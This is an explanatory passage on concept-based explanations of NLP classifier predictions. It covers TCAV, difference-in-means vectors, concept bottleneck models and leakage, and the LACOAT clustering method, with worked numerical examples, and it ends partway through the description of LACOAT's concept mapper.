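# Latent and Supervised Concept-Based Explanations of NLP Model Predictions

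## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation explains a language model's prediction using ideas a person could name, such as praise for a film's acting, rather than single words. Such explanations are easiest to understand for a text classifier, a model that assigns each text to one of a few classes. A sentiment classifier, for example, sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

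A classifier labels this invented review positive: "The plot creaks, but both leads are superb and the last scene is quietly devastating." Here are three possible explanations of that label, with made-up scores.

| Explanation | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | superb +0.5, devastating +0.2, creaks −0.2 |
| A concept defined in advance | "Praise for the acting": +0.6 towards positive |
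| A latent concept | Five sentences from the training reviews, among them "She carries every scene" and "A career-best turn from the villain" |

An attribution is a score for how much an input word or a concept contributed to a prediction, so the scores for single words are attributions. "Praise for the acting" is a concept, which is a property of text that a person could name and that the model represents somewhere in its internal numbers. Somebody had to think of this concept beforehand and collect examples of it. Researchers have done this with real sentiment classifiers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions a case that used the concepts "Positive Adjectives" and "Neutral" and relied on concept activation vectors, which are directions in the model's internal numbers that separate examples of a labelled concept from other examples.

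*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) introduced LACOAT, a method that sorts a model's internal vectors into groups and explains a prediction with the group that fits the input best. Each group is a latent concept, meaning that nobody named it or specified it in advance. For film reviews, the paper shows five training sentences drawn at random from the group, and the reader has to work out what they have in common.

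### From text to hidden states

Both kinds of concept explanation start from the numbers inside the model. The usual example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts an extra token called [CLS] in front. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that does not yet depend on the rest of the text. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. To update a token's vector, each layer weights every token in the text by its relevance to that token and uses the weighted mixture of their vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. The BERT-based news classifier in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) has hidden states of 768 numbers each.

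Because of the mixing, the hidden state of "devastating" in the film review, where the word appears near "superb" and "quietly", can be far from its hidden state in a report on an earthquake. Yu and colleagues traced such changes through the 12 layers of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that they had trained on film reviews. For one negative review, the most influential token at the start of the network belonged to a group of comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. At layer 6, the group consisted mostly of negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the most influential token was [CLS], and its group represented whole sentences that resembled the review.

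The [CLS] token has no meaning of its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, describes how a classification head, a small last step, turns the token's final hidden state into class probabilities. The head receives nothing else, so this one vector must contain all the information the prediction depends on. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tries to ease this requirement by also using other tokens and layers. The survey also notes that those tokens and layers hold useful information missing from the [CLS] vector. An explanation of the final [CLS] vector can therefore cover the head's entire input and still miss information the model discarded earlier. Word attribution at this depth is of no use to a reader because it gives all the credit to [CLS].

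To explain a prediction, researchers pick a layer and cut the model there. The part before the cut, *h*, turns a text *x* into a hidden state. The part after the cut, *g*, turns that hidden state into class scores. The whole classifier is then

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)).

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cuts the model just before the final step, so for a BERT-style model *h*(*x*) is the [CLS] vector. An earlier cut leaves more of the computation in *g*. In either case, the explanation describes the hidden state at the cut in terms of concepts. To check that description, one can change the hidden state, run *g* again and see whether the predicted class changes.

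### A set of concepts, their importance and their display

Poché and colleagues break every concept explanation into three parts: a set of concepts, a score for each concept's importance, and a way of showing each concept to a reader.

The set of concepts converts the hidden state into a shorter or more orderly list of numbers, one per concept. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a function that takes a hidden state and returns a single number, where a positive number means that the concept is active. The definition is deliberately loose enough to fit both a direction derived from labelled examples and a unit that an algorithm found on its own. Many methods also need to rebuild an approximate hidden state from the concept numbers so that *g* can run on it.

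Poché and colleagues calculate a concept's importance by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the class score changes as that activation grows. If "praise for the acting" has an activation of 2 in the film review and each further unit raises the positive score by 0.3, its importance is 0.6, as in the table above.

The display is the part that is easiest to overlook. Researchers have tried word clouds, example texts with the important words marked, and short labels written by people or by another language model. Poché and colleagues regard the choice as an open question, and it can affect whether people understand a concept. When Kerrigan and colleagues had five doctoral students explore a news classifier through short snippets of text, some snippets gave too little context for the students to work out the concept, though the concept itself may have been good. A common request was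 to see the whole article.

All three explanations of the film review are local, meaning that each covers a single prediction. A global explanation covers a whole class, or the model in general. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, argued for global explanations because local explanations of two inputs in the same class can contradict each other, and anyone who wants a conclusion about the class has to inspect the inputs one by one. The two kinds are compatible, and *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) derives both from the same set of concepts.

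A concept's global score depends on how its local scores are combined. Poché and colleagues take the concept's largest local importance among the training texts that the model assigns to a class, so one unusual text can determine the score. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* that averaging over the whole dataset undervalues a concept that rarely occurs but determines the prediction when it does. They therefore report both the overall average and the average over the texts that activate the concept.

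The methods described so far add an explanation to an already trained model. A concept bottleneck model is instead built around concepts from the start. It first predicts a set of labelled concepts and then predicts the class from those, so its explanation is part of the computation. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) list "concept leakage" as the first major flaw that researchers found in such models, in which the number for a concept also carries information unrelated to the concept's name. Kim and colleagues also observed that rebuilding is expensive for anyone who already has a model that works well.

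### Supervised and latent concepts

A supervised concept method uses concepts that people define in advance with examples or labels, such as 50 reviews that praise the acting and 50 that don't. A latent method finds concepts in the model's hidden states without concept labels, and someone then has to work out what each one means.

Authors also use the word "supervised" in other ways, sometimes within a single paper. Le Bail and colleagues call the method of Kim and colleagues supervised because it requires example sets for each concept. They also call their own method, ClassifSAE, supervised, though it uses no concept labels. ClassifSAE trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few active units, and treats each unit as a latent concept. Alongside it they train a small classifier to copy the class that the explained model predicted, and this class is the only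 supervision. Sinha and Zhang use the opposite word for much the same situation. They treat task labels as weak supervision, but call a method that learns concepts from task labels alone "completely unsupervised" in the concept space.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) uses "unsupervised" in another sense, for image concept bottleneck models built by matching each image against a ready-made bank of named concepts. No one annotated the images, but the concepts were listed before the method ran, so they are not latent.

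Latent and supervised methods are best distinguished by who fixed the meaning of the concepts, and when. Training on class labels or on the model's own predictions steers a method towards concepts that bear on the decision, but it cannot make the method separate acting from plot, because the "positive" label is the same for both. ClassifSAE is therefore a latent method, regardless of what its authors call it.

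### Faithfulness, readability and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Readability is how easily a person can tell what a concept means. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

A concept can easily be readable without being faithful, or faithful without being readable. Suppose the classifier had learned that long reviews tend to be positive. "Praise for the acting" would then be a readable and plausible explanation of its prediction, but a false one. A group of long reviews with nothing else in common would be faithful but would look like noise to a reader. Li and colleagues found correlations of only 0.0 to 0.3 between their measures of faithfulness and readability for concepts in Pythia-70M, a small general language model. This evidence comes from one small model that isn't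 a classifier, but it is reason enough not to assume that a clear concept is faithful.

Plausibility is the easiest of the three to obtain. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that free-text explanations from large language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Yu and colleagues saw this problem when they used ChatGPT to put latent concepts into words. When they also gave it the predicted label, it wrote an explanation connecting the review, the concept and the label even when the label was wrong. They then left the label out of the prompt.

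Researchers test faithfulness by changing the model's hidden state rather than relying on a reader. In ablation, they remove a single concept from the hidden state and see how the prediction changes. To test the whole set of concepts, they replace the hidden state with its reconstruction from those concepts and measure recovery accuracy, the share of predictions that stay the same.

### Why researchers moved from words to concepts, and from labels to latent concepts

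The highlighted words in the film review include "devastating", which has a positive score. A reader can guess why, but the score doesn't explain it. Yu and colleagues give the example of "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. Highlighting the word doesn't show which of these the model used. Li and colleagues make the more general point that attribution shows which parts of the input influenced the prediction, but not how the model interpreted them.

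*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025), a paper on a software library for explanations, describes how this could work in debugging. A model that recognises emotions keeps making mistakes although the highlighted words look sensible. Concept explanations for each class suggest that the model does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and further checks reveal that two data sources numbered the classes differently, which caused the mistakes. The scenario was written to demonstrate the tool, so it illustrates the argument but provides little evidence for it.

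Firmer evidence comes from an image experiment described in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022). Fifty people had to decide whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. When shown maps of the influential pixels, 52% answered correctly, about what guessing would give. When shown concept scores, they were almost always right. However, the test suited concepts unusually well, because the experimenters knew the two possible answers beforehand and could define a concept for each. Someone with no idea what a film-review classifier relies on would find it harder to choose which concepts to test.

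The main argument for latent concepts is that a fixed set of concepts can miss what the model has learned for itself, as Feldhus and Kopf warn. They add that datasets with human labels exclude concepts that are not obvious to people. Yeh and colleagues describe how this might go unnoticed when several labelled concepts are mildly related to the prediction but the one that drives it is not on the list.

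The other argument is about the human effort of annotation, and it holds less consistently across methods. Sinha and Zhang write of the "enormous human cost" of annotating concepts. That is fair for a concept bottleneck model that needs concept labels throughout its training data, but less fair for concept activation vectors, since Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with 30 images per concept, collected with a search engine. Someone still has to choose those examples, and Poché and colleagues note in *ConSim* that building such sets often introduces the builder's bias.

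Latent methods avoid that labour at the start but require some of it at the end. Kerrigan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for a classifier with only four news topics, and it has 6,144 unnamed units, far too many for anyone to go through.

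## Explaining predictions with concepts defined in advance

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the best-known method for checking whether a trained classifier relies on a particular concept. Kim and colleagues developed it for image classifiers, and other researchers later applied it to text. For example, to test whether a film-review classifier relies on praise for the acting, TCAV represents that concept as a direction in the hidden states at one layer, then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for "positive".

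### From example texts to a TCAV score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts that contain the concept, such as 50 reviews that praise the acting, and a batch of random texts for contrast.
2. Run both sets through the model and record their hidden states at the chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of hidden states. Its boundary is a flat surface, or a line in two dimensions. The vector at right angles to that boundary (its normal), pointing to the concept's side and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector *v*.
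4. Take inputs from the class under study. For each input *x*, compute the gradient of the class score, which lists how fast the score grows as each number in the hidden state grows. Multiply the gradient by *v*, entry by entry, and add up the products. The result is the directional derivative *S*(*x*) = ∇*g*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*, where *g* here stands for the score of that one class.
5. Report the share of inputs for which *S*(*x*) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

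Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and that the fitted boundary is the line 4*a* + 3*b* = 12, with the acting reviews above it. The vector (4, 3) is at right angles to this line and has length 5, so *v* = (0.8, 0.6). Five positive reviews have these made-up gradients:

| Review | Gradient | *S* = gradient · *v* |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
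| C | (−1, 2) | −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| E | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of each value, so review B, at 0.2, adds as much to it as review A, at 2.2. Those signs depend on the vector's exact angle. If another batch of random texts had tilted the vector to (0.6, 0.8), review B's value would have been −0.2 and the score would have been 0.6. If everything after the cut is linear, all inputs share the same gradient, so the score for any one vector can only be 0 or 1.

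### The significance test

A linear classifier can find some boundary between almost any two sets of texts, so even a "concept" made of random texts yields a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the concept vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In one image model, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer, but the test filtered it out.

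Comparing a concept's score with 0.5 assumes that a meaningless vector raises the class score for half the inputs. Researchers working on text often compare it with the scores of random concepts instead. In *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), which examines how a toxicity classifier uses sentiment, a concept counts as important only if its scores differ significantly from those of a concept built from random examples.

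### Two studies of abusive-language classifiers

In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) used TCAV to work out why classifiers trained on older data missed much of the anti-Asian abuse that came with the pandemic. They measured detection with F1, which is 1 only if a classifier has no misses and no false alarms. A RoBERTa classifier trained on about 44,000 Wikipedia comments scored 0.69 on COVID-HATE, a set of pandemic tweets in which 85% of the abuse was explicit, meaning it contained insults or profanity. The same classifier scored 0.27 on East-Asian Prejudice, where only 8% of the abuse was explicit.

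Each concept was defined by 100 hand-picked tweets and represented by 1,000 vectors, each the average hidden state of five of those tweets. The inputs were 2,000 random tweets. The table gives the average TCAV scores for the "abusive" class.

| Training data | Random tweets | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit abuse, from East-Asian Prejudice | Implicit abuse, from COVID-HATE | General hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
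| Wikipedia comments | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| General tweets | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The two general classifiers were sensitive to explicit abuse but not significantly to implicit abuse, which is consistent with their detection scores. The classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice was sensitive to both. Its sensitivity score of 0.87 may be partly due to concept examples from the same dataset, but its score of 0.70 is based on tweets collected elsewhere.

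The scores varied widely between individual vectors. The Wikipedia classifier's average score of 0.32 has a standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.47 for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Most of the 1,000 vectors must have scored near 0 or 1, depending on which five tweets went into them.

By the formula, a score of 0 means that a step towards the random tweets almost never raised the abuse score. The average of ordinary tweets probably lies in the part of the hidden-state space that the model classifies as harmless, so the baseline here is 0 rather than 0.5. Nejadgholi and colleagues instead read a score of 0 as no association with abuse, and list several possible causes, including a concept missing from the training data and examples with too little in common.

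The 2022 study also used the vectors to choose training data. The researchers mixed each new tweet into the set of explicit examples and measured how far the TCAV score fell, assuming that a large fall marks implicit abuse. Retraining the Wikipedia classifier with the 3,000 tweets that had the lowest scores raised its F1 on East-Asian Prejudice from 0.27 to 0.61. Adding 4,000 tweets chosen for the classifier's low confidence raised F1 to 0.54, and adding the whole training set of 16,000 raised it to 0.58. The researchers picked the best number of added tweets using results on East-Asian Prejudice itself, so 0.61 is probably slightly too high, but their selection also did better at most other sizes.

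A score based only on the signs of the directional derivatives can't distinguish a classifier that gives a concept some weight from one that relies on little else. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) therefore added up the positive directional derivatives and divided by the number of inputs. In the film example, this magnitude score is (2.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.1) / 5 = 0.78. They applied both scores to three public abuse classifiers, named after their training data (Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval). The concept they tested was the use of negative emotion words to describe a protected group, which often signals abuse but also occurs in sentences that condemn abuse.

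The Jigsaw and TweetEval classifiers both had the maximum TCAV score of 1. Random concepts averaged 0.7 for both, so 0.5 would have been the wrong baseline here too. The magnitude was 0.04 for Jigsaw and 0.15 for TweetEval. On a separate set of sentences, TweetEval was the worst at distinguishing 140 hateful ones from 140 that denounce hate, as expected from its higher magnitude.

The agreement was weaker for single emotions. For anger, Civil Comments and TweetEval had nearly equal over-reliance scores on the test sentences (0.35 and 0.36), but their magnitudes were 0.02 and 0.17. According to the study, its scores should not be read as absolute values. Given the mismatch on anger and a sample of only three classifiers, even the ranking needs to be checked against real test sentences.

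### Difference-in-means vectors

Step 3 of TCAV calls for training a linear classifier. Nejadgholi and colleagues tried this in the 2022 study but abandoned it because the results varied too much with the choice of random texts to be reproducible. This is probably because each hidden state has hundreds of numbers and there are only a few hundred texts, so many different boundaries separate the two sets perfectly, each with its own normal.

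A difference-in-means vector requires no fitting. It is the average hidden state of the texts with the concept minus the average hidden state of the texts without it. If the acting reviews average (5, 4) and the others average (1, 1), the difference is (4, 3), the same direction as in the worked example. Subtracting also removes whatever the two sets share, which the plain averages in the 2022 study kept. Like a trained classifier, however, the vector can also capture other differences between the sets. If the acting reviews are also longer, for example, part of the vector represents length.

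In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made such vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, including honesty and deception. A person wrote one sentence describing each pair, and language models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side, which cost $0.48 per pair. The researchers ran the stories through six general language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. These models were not classifiers, so the results are relevant to building vectors rather than to explaining a label.

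Their most useful finding is that a vector can separate texts well with far fewer examples than it needs for a stable direction, which matters because TCAV depends on the direction. With eight stories per side, a vector ranked a random story from the concept's side above one from the opposite side 81% to 93% of the time. But two vectors made from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories per side and above 0.99 between vectors made from two halves of the full set.

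Scherbakov and colleagues treat a concept and its opposite as a single unit because the same concept gives different vectors when set against different opposites. Kim and colleagues had used this dependence deliberately. They sometimes replaced the random examples with examples of a rival concept, for instance comparing black hair with brown hair, to get a vector for the difference between the two.

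### Concept bottleneck models for text

A concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in, whereas TCAV examines a classifier that has already been trained. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) divides a concept bottleneck model into an encoder that predicts the concept scores and a classifier head that predicts the label from those scores alone.

The head is usually linear, so a reader can check how the concept scores add up to the prediction's score. Suppose "praises the acting" has a score of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for the positive class, and "complains about the plot" has a score of 0.7 and a weight of −1.5. Their contributions are 1.8 and −1.05, which add up to 0.75. A reader who finds no complaint about the plot in the review can set that score to 0, which raises the total to 1.8.

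There are three ways to train the encoder and the head. According to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026), joint training on concepts and labels gives the best task accuracy. Independent training, in which the head learns from the true concept labels, gives the most accurate concepts but lowers task accuracy. Sequential training trains the encoder first, then trains the head on the encoder's predictions, which combines the drawbacks of the other two methods.

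*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) scaled the idea to text datasets with more than half a million examples. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, 208 in all for the film-review dataset SST2. A sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, scores how well each concept matches each training text. A correction step then sets a concept's score to zero if the concept was listed for a class other than the text's true label. The language model learns to predict the corrected scores, and a linear layer then learns to predict the label from them, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The table compares test accuracy with that of RoBERTa fine-tuned without a bottleneck.

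| Dataset | Bottleneck, no correction | Bottleneck, with correction | Unrestricted RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Later bottleneck models also perform nearly as well as their unrestricted counterparts. Moreau and colleagues classified news articles with pictures and reached 98.1% with a jointly trained bottleneck, compared with 98.5% without one. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds its bottleneck from sparse autoencoder units instead of a predefined list of concepts. With about 94 units, it reached 90.4% on AG News, 0.2 points below the model it was copying.

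Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, also let the bottleneck learn its own concepts, because the evidence that matters in a text depends on task and context and is hard to list beforehand. Their model was about as accurate as an unrestricted one on toxicity but less accurate on fine-grained emotions, especially rare ones. The accuracy lost by adding a bottleneck thus seems to depend on the task, and news topics are an easy case.

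The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a general language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained with a concept layer from the start. It has more than 33,000 machine-labelled concepts. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. In their controlled runs, which test this more directly, the concept layer brought a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased.

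### Leakage

High accuracy may also come from concept leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose a film-review bottleneck scores "praises the acting" at 0.95 when a review that praises the acting is positive overall and at 0.85 when it is negative. A reader would interpret both scores as "yes", but the prediction head can use the difference between them to recover the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

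*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to the design. Training requires each unit to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent the unit from containing other information. The paper proposes also requiring the concept to predict the unit.

Moreau and colleagues measure leakage in terms of mutual information *I*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true labels *c* and predicted scores *ĉ*, and a task label *y* with total uncertainty *H*(*y*), the leakage is

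max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

With two equally common classes, *H*(*y*) is 1 bit. If the true labels for "praises the acting" provide 0.2 bits of information about the class and the predicted scores provide 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. A similar formula measures how much information one concept's score contains about another concept. In the news model with 98.1% accuracy, concepts the model detected poorly leaked more, and concepts that leaked task information tended to leak information about other concepts too. Leakage also makes manual corrections unreliable, because replacing a wrong concept score with the right one can make the prediction worse.

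*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a blunter test on images, in which the concept labels are shuffled among the training images, so that the labels no longer relate to their images, and the model is retrained. If a model predicts only through the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance. The accuracy of a model with strict yes-or-no concept values fell to chance or close to it. A "label-free" bottleneck stayed almost as accurate as before, so its accuracy can't have depended on what the concepts meant. However, Sinha and Zhang cite work in which yes-or-no values leaked significantly more than graded ones, so it remains unsettled whether strict values help.

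For text, the correction step of Sun and colleagues is questionable because it uses the true class label to change the concept scores from which the model learns. ChatGPT listed "Overpriced" under negative reviews, so every positive review gets a training score of zero for that concept, even if it complains about the price. The corrected scores therefore contain information about the class label, which probably explains much of the gain of one to five points in the table. A leakage measure that treated the corrected scores as the true concept labels would not detect this problem.

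In Sun and colleagues' human evaluation, raters scored how well each model's concepts fitted the texts that activated them most. The corrected model scored 4.12 out of 5, while a model with concepts labelled by a language model scored 2.75. But raters who see only the strongest activations cannot notice the false zeros.

### Incomplete concept sets

One cause of leakage is a concept list that is too short. When the named concepts don't suffice for the task, training rewards the model for encoding the missing information in them. One common remedy is a side channel, a second path from the hidden state to the label that carries the information the concepts leave out, but part of every prediction then bypasses the named concepts. Moreau and colleagues describe a text model whose side channel is removed after training.

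The head may also come to rely on the side channel instead of the concepts. Sun and colleagues had this problem when they extended their bottleneck to text generation. No list of concepts could cover everything a model might write about, so they added unnamed units, which they trained to contain as little information about the named concepts as possible. When they turned up one concept unit on DBpedia, the generated text belonged to that class 76% of the time, compared with 21% without this training. Steerling-8B also combines its named concepts with unknown ones.

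### What labels cost, and how they bias an explanation

A bottleneck needs a label for every concept in every training text. For DBpedia, with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, that means 266,560,000 labels, too many for human annotators. Sun and colleagues judged even language-model labels too expensive at that scale. Labelling 1,000 texts per dataset with an 8-billion-parameter model took 8.8 hours, while their embedding model scored their largest datasets in about 1.6 hours.

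Language models have made concepts much easier to label, but only through shortcuts, each of which introduces its own errors. Embedding similarity measures whether a text is near a concept in meaning, so "nobody could call the acting superb" may well score high for superb acting. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hate speech and replies to it, instead asks a language model a question about each descriptive adjective and uses the probability that the answer begins with "yes". This gives graded scores but requires a separate query for each adjective on each text. Because such labels vary in reliability, *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) estimates how uncertain each label is and takes that into account in training.

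The choice of which concepts to look for can introduce bias before anyone labels a text. A language model asked to list concepts for "negative review" will probably produce sensible reasons for disliking something, not shortcuts such as review length. Human choices are also narrow. For instance, Nejadgholi and colleagues generated their 2023 examples from sentences that describe a group with an emotion word. They note that a writer's own expression of anger would be a different concept, which they did not test.

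### Why a readable name is not enough

The person who collects the examples names the concept vector, but the examples may have something else in common. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and then sorted pictures of stripes by how close they were to it. Pictures of pinstripes ranked closest, presumably because the CEOs wore suits. The significance test does not detect this problem, since a vector for business suits would come out much the same in all 500 fits.

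In the abuse study, the same concept name, "implicit anti-Asian abuse", had an average score of 0.00 for the Wikipedia classifier with examples from one dataset and 0.32 with examples from the other. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that even with fixed examples, the vectors for one concept at two layers may have different effects, and that a concept's vector can be entangled with those of other concepts.

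Units in a bottleneck have the same problem. Sun and colleagues removed the "Overpriced" unit from their Yelp model, and the predictions for 2,726 reviews switched from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly saying that something was overpriced. In the other 564, the unit had made the prediction negative without a clear complaint about the price.

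A practical way to check a vector or unit is to sort fresh texts by their score on it and read a sample from the top, middle and bottom. Scherbakov and colleagues automated part of this check. They searched 128,000 real chats and as many web passages with each vector, and had another language model judge the strongest matches. For every pair and every model family, they found at least one real text that clearly expressed the concept, and for nearly all pairs they found at least 16. This shows that the vectors can detect their concepts outside the synthetic stories, but not how many of the other strong matches were about something else.

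## Explaining a prediction with clusters of word representations

TCAV and concept bottleneck models can only report on concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), the clustering method of Yu and colleagues, needs no such list. It has four modules:

1. The concept discoverer clusters the hidden states of the training texts, separately for each layer.
2. The prediction attributor picks the tokens of the new text that influenced the prediction most.
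3. The concept mapper assigns each of those tokens to a cluster, and LACOAT shows these clusters to the reader.
4. The "PlausiFyer", which is ChatGPT with a fixed prompt, describes in words how the text relates to the cluster.

### Clustering the hidden states

The concept discoverer runs the training texts through the classifier and stores the hidden state of each word. If the classifier splits a word into pieces, the concept discoverer averages the pieces' hidden states. For tasks that label a whole text, it also stores each text's [CLS] vector and treats it as one more word. A cluster can therefore contain words, whole texts or both.

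The clustering is hierarchical. Every vector starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm merges two clusters at a time until a chosen number, *K*, remain. Ward's criterion determines which two to merge. It picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the average of their cluster. If clusters A and B have *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> members and averages *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub>, merging them adds

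*n*<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>B</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>) × ‖*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>‖².

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, with "superb" at 1, "stunning" at 2, "dull" at 6 and "tedious" at 9. Merging "superb" and "stunning" adds ½ × 1² = 0.5, the least of any pair, so the algorithm merges them first. Merging "dull" and "tedious" would then add ½ × 3² = 4.5, while merging "dull" with the first cluster would add ⅔ × 4.5² = 13.5, so the algorithm merges "dull" and "tedious" next. This leaves one cluster of praise and one of criticism. With *K* = 2, the algorithm stops here, before merging the two, which would add 36.

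Yu and colleagues used 400 clusters for film reviews and for MNLI, the task of predicting whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used 600 for toxic comments and for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

Hierarchical clustering can't handle every word in a large training set, so they dropped words that occur fewer than five times, kept 20 random occurrences of each remaining word, and kept every [CLS] vector. The cap of 20 is based on the assumption that a word has at most 20 different uses, but a random sample may miss some of them. A use that makes up 5% of a word's occurrences has about a 36% chance of being left out.

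The clustering step comes from *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to BERT before any training on a particular task and formed 1,000 clusters from about 210,000 words of news text. Three annotators looked at 279 of the clusters and found 243 (87%) meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and a neighbouring one contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. Another put "Moms" and "Granny" together with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's gender. Latent methods can find groups like this one, which few people would have thought to test for. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) later applied the same clustering to fine-tuned models, which have had further training on a particular task.

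*K* has no natural value, so how specific a LACOAT explanation is depends partly on the researcher's choice. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard ways of choosing *K* and found neither reliable. They chose 1,000 to avoid both very large clusters and clusters with only a few different words. Their annotators also judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still be meaningful if merged with the closest cluster in the hierarchy. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and one of British rock bands would form a cluster of rock bands in general.

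### From a new review to a cluster

The prediction attributor uses integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. Instead of taking the gradient only at the actual hidden state, this method averages it along a straight path from a vector of zeros to that hidden state. If *g* is the class score and *z* contains the hidden states at the chosen layer, the attribution of a single number *z*<sub>i</sub> is

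*z*<sub>i</sub> × ∫₀¹ ∂*g*(α*z*)/∂*z*<sub>i</sub> dα,

and a token's attribution is the sum over its numbers. Yu and colleagues approximate the integral with 500 steps.

The averaging matters when a score levels off. Suppose the score rises by 1 as *z*<sub>i</sub> goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *z*<sub>i</sub> = 2 the ordinary gradient is 0, which suggests *z*<sub>i</sub> contributed nothing. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the amount *z*<sub>i</sub> added to the score.

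The module then takes tokens from highest attribution to lowest until they account for at least half of the total. The invented review from earlier reads, "The plot creaks, but both leads are superb and the last scene is quietly devastating." If "superb" has 32% of the attribution at layer 6 and "devastating" has 21%, the module keeps those two words and drops the rest, including "creaks". At the last layer it keeps only [CLS], which has all the attribution.

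Next, the concept mapper has to place these hidden states in clusters that the algorithm formed without them. Dalvi and colleagues had first tried assigning each new word to the cluster with the nearest average. This was inaccurate because the clusters have irregular shapes, so they switched to logistic regression, and LACOAT does the same. The regression learns a vector of weights *w*<sub>k</sub> and a constant *b*<sub>k</sub> for each cluster *k*, and gives a new hidden state *z* the probability

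*p*(*k*) = exp(*w*<sub>k</sub> · *z* + *b*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*w*<sub>j</sub> · *z* + *b*<sub>j</sub>).
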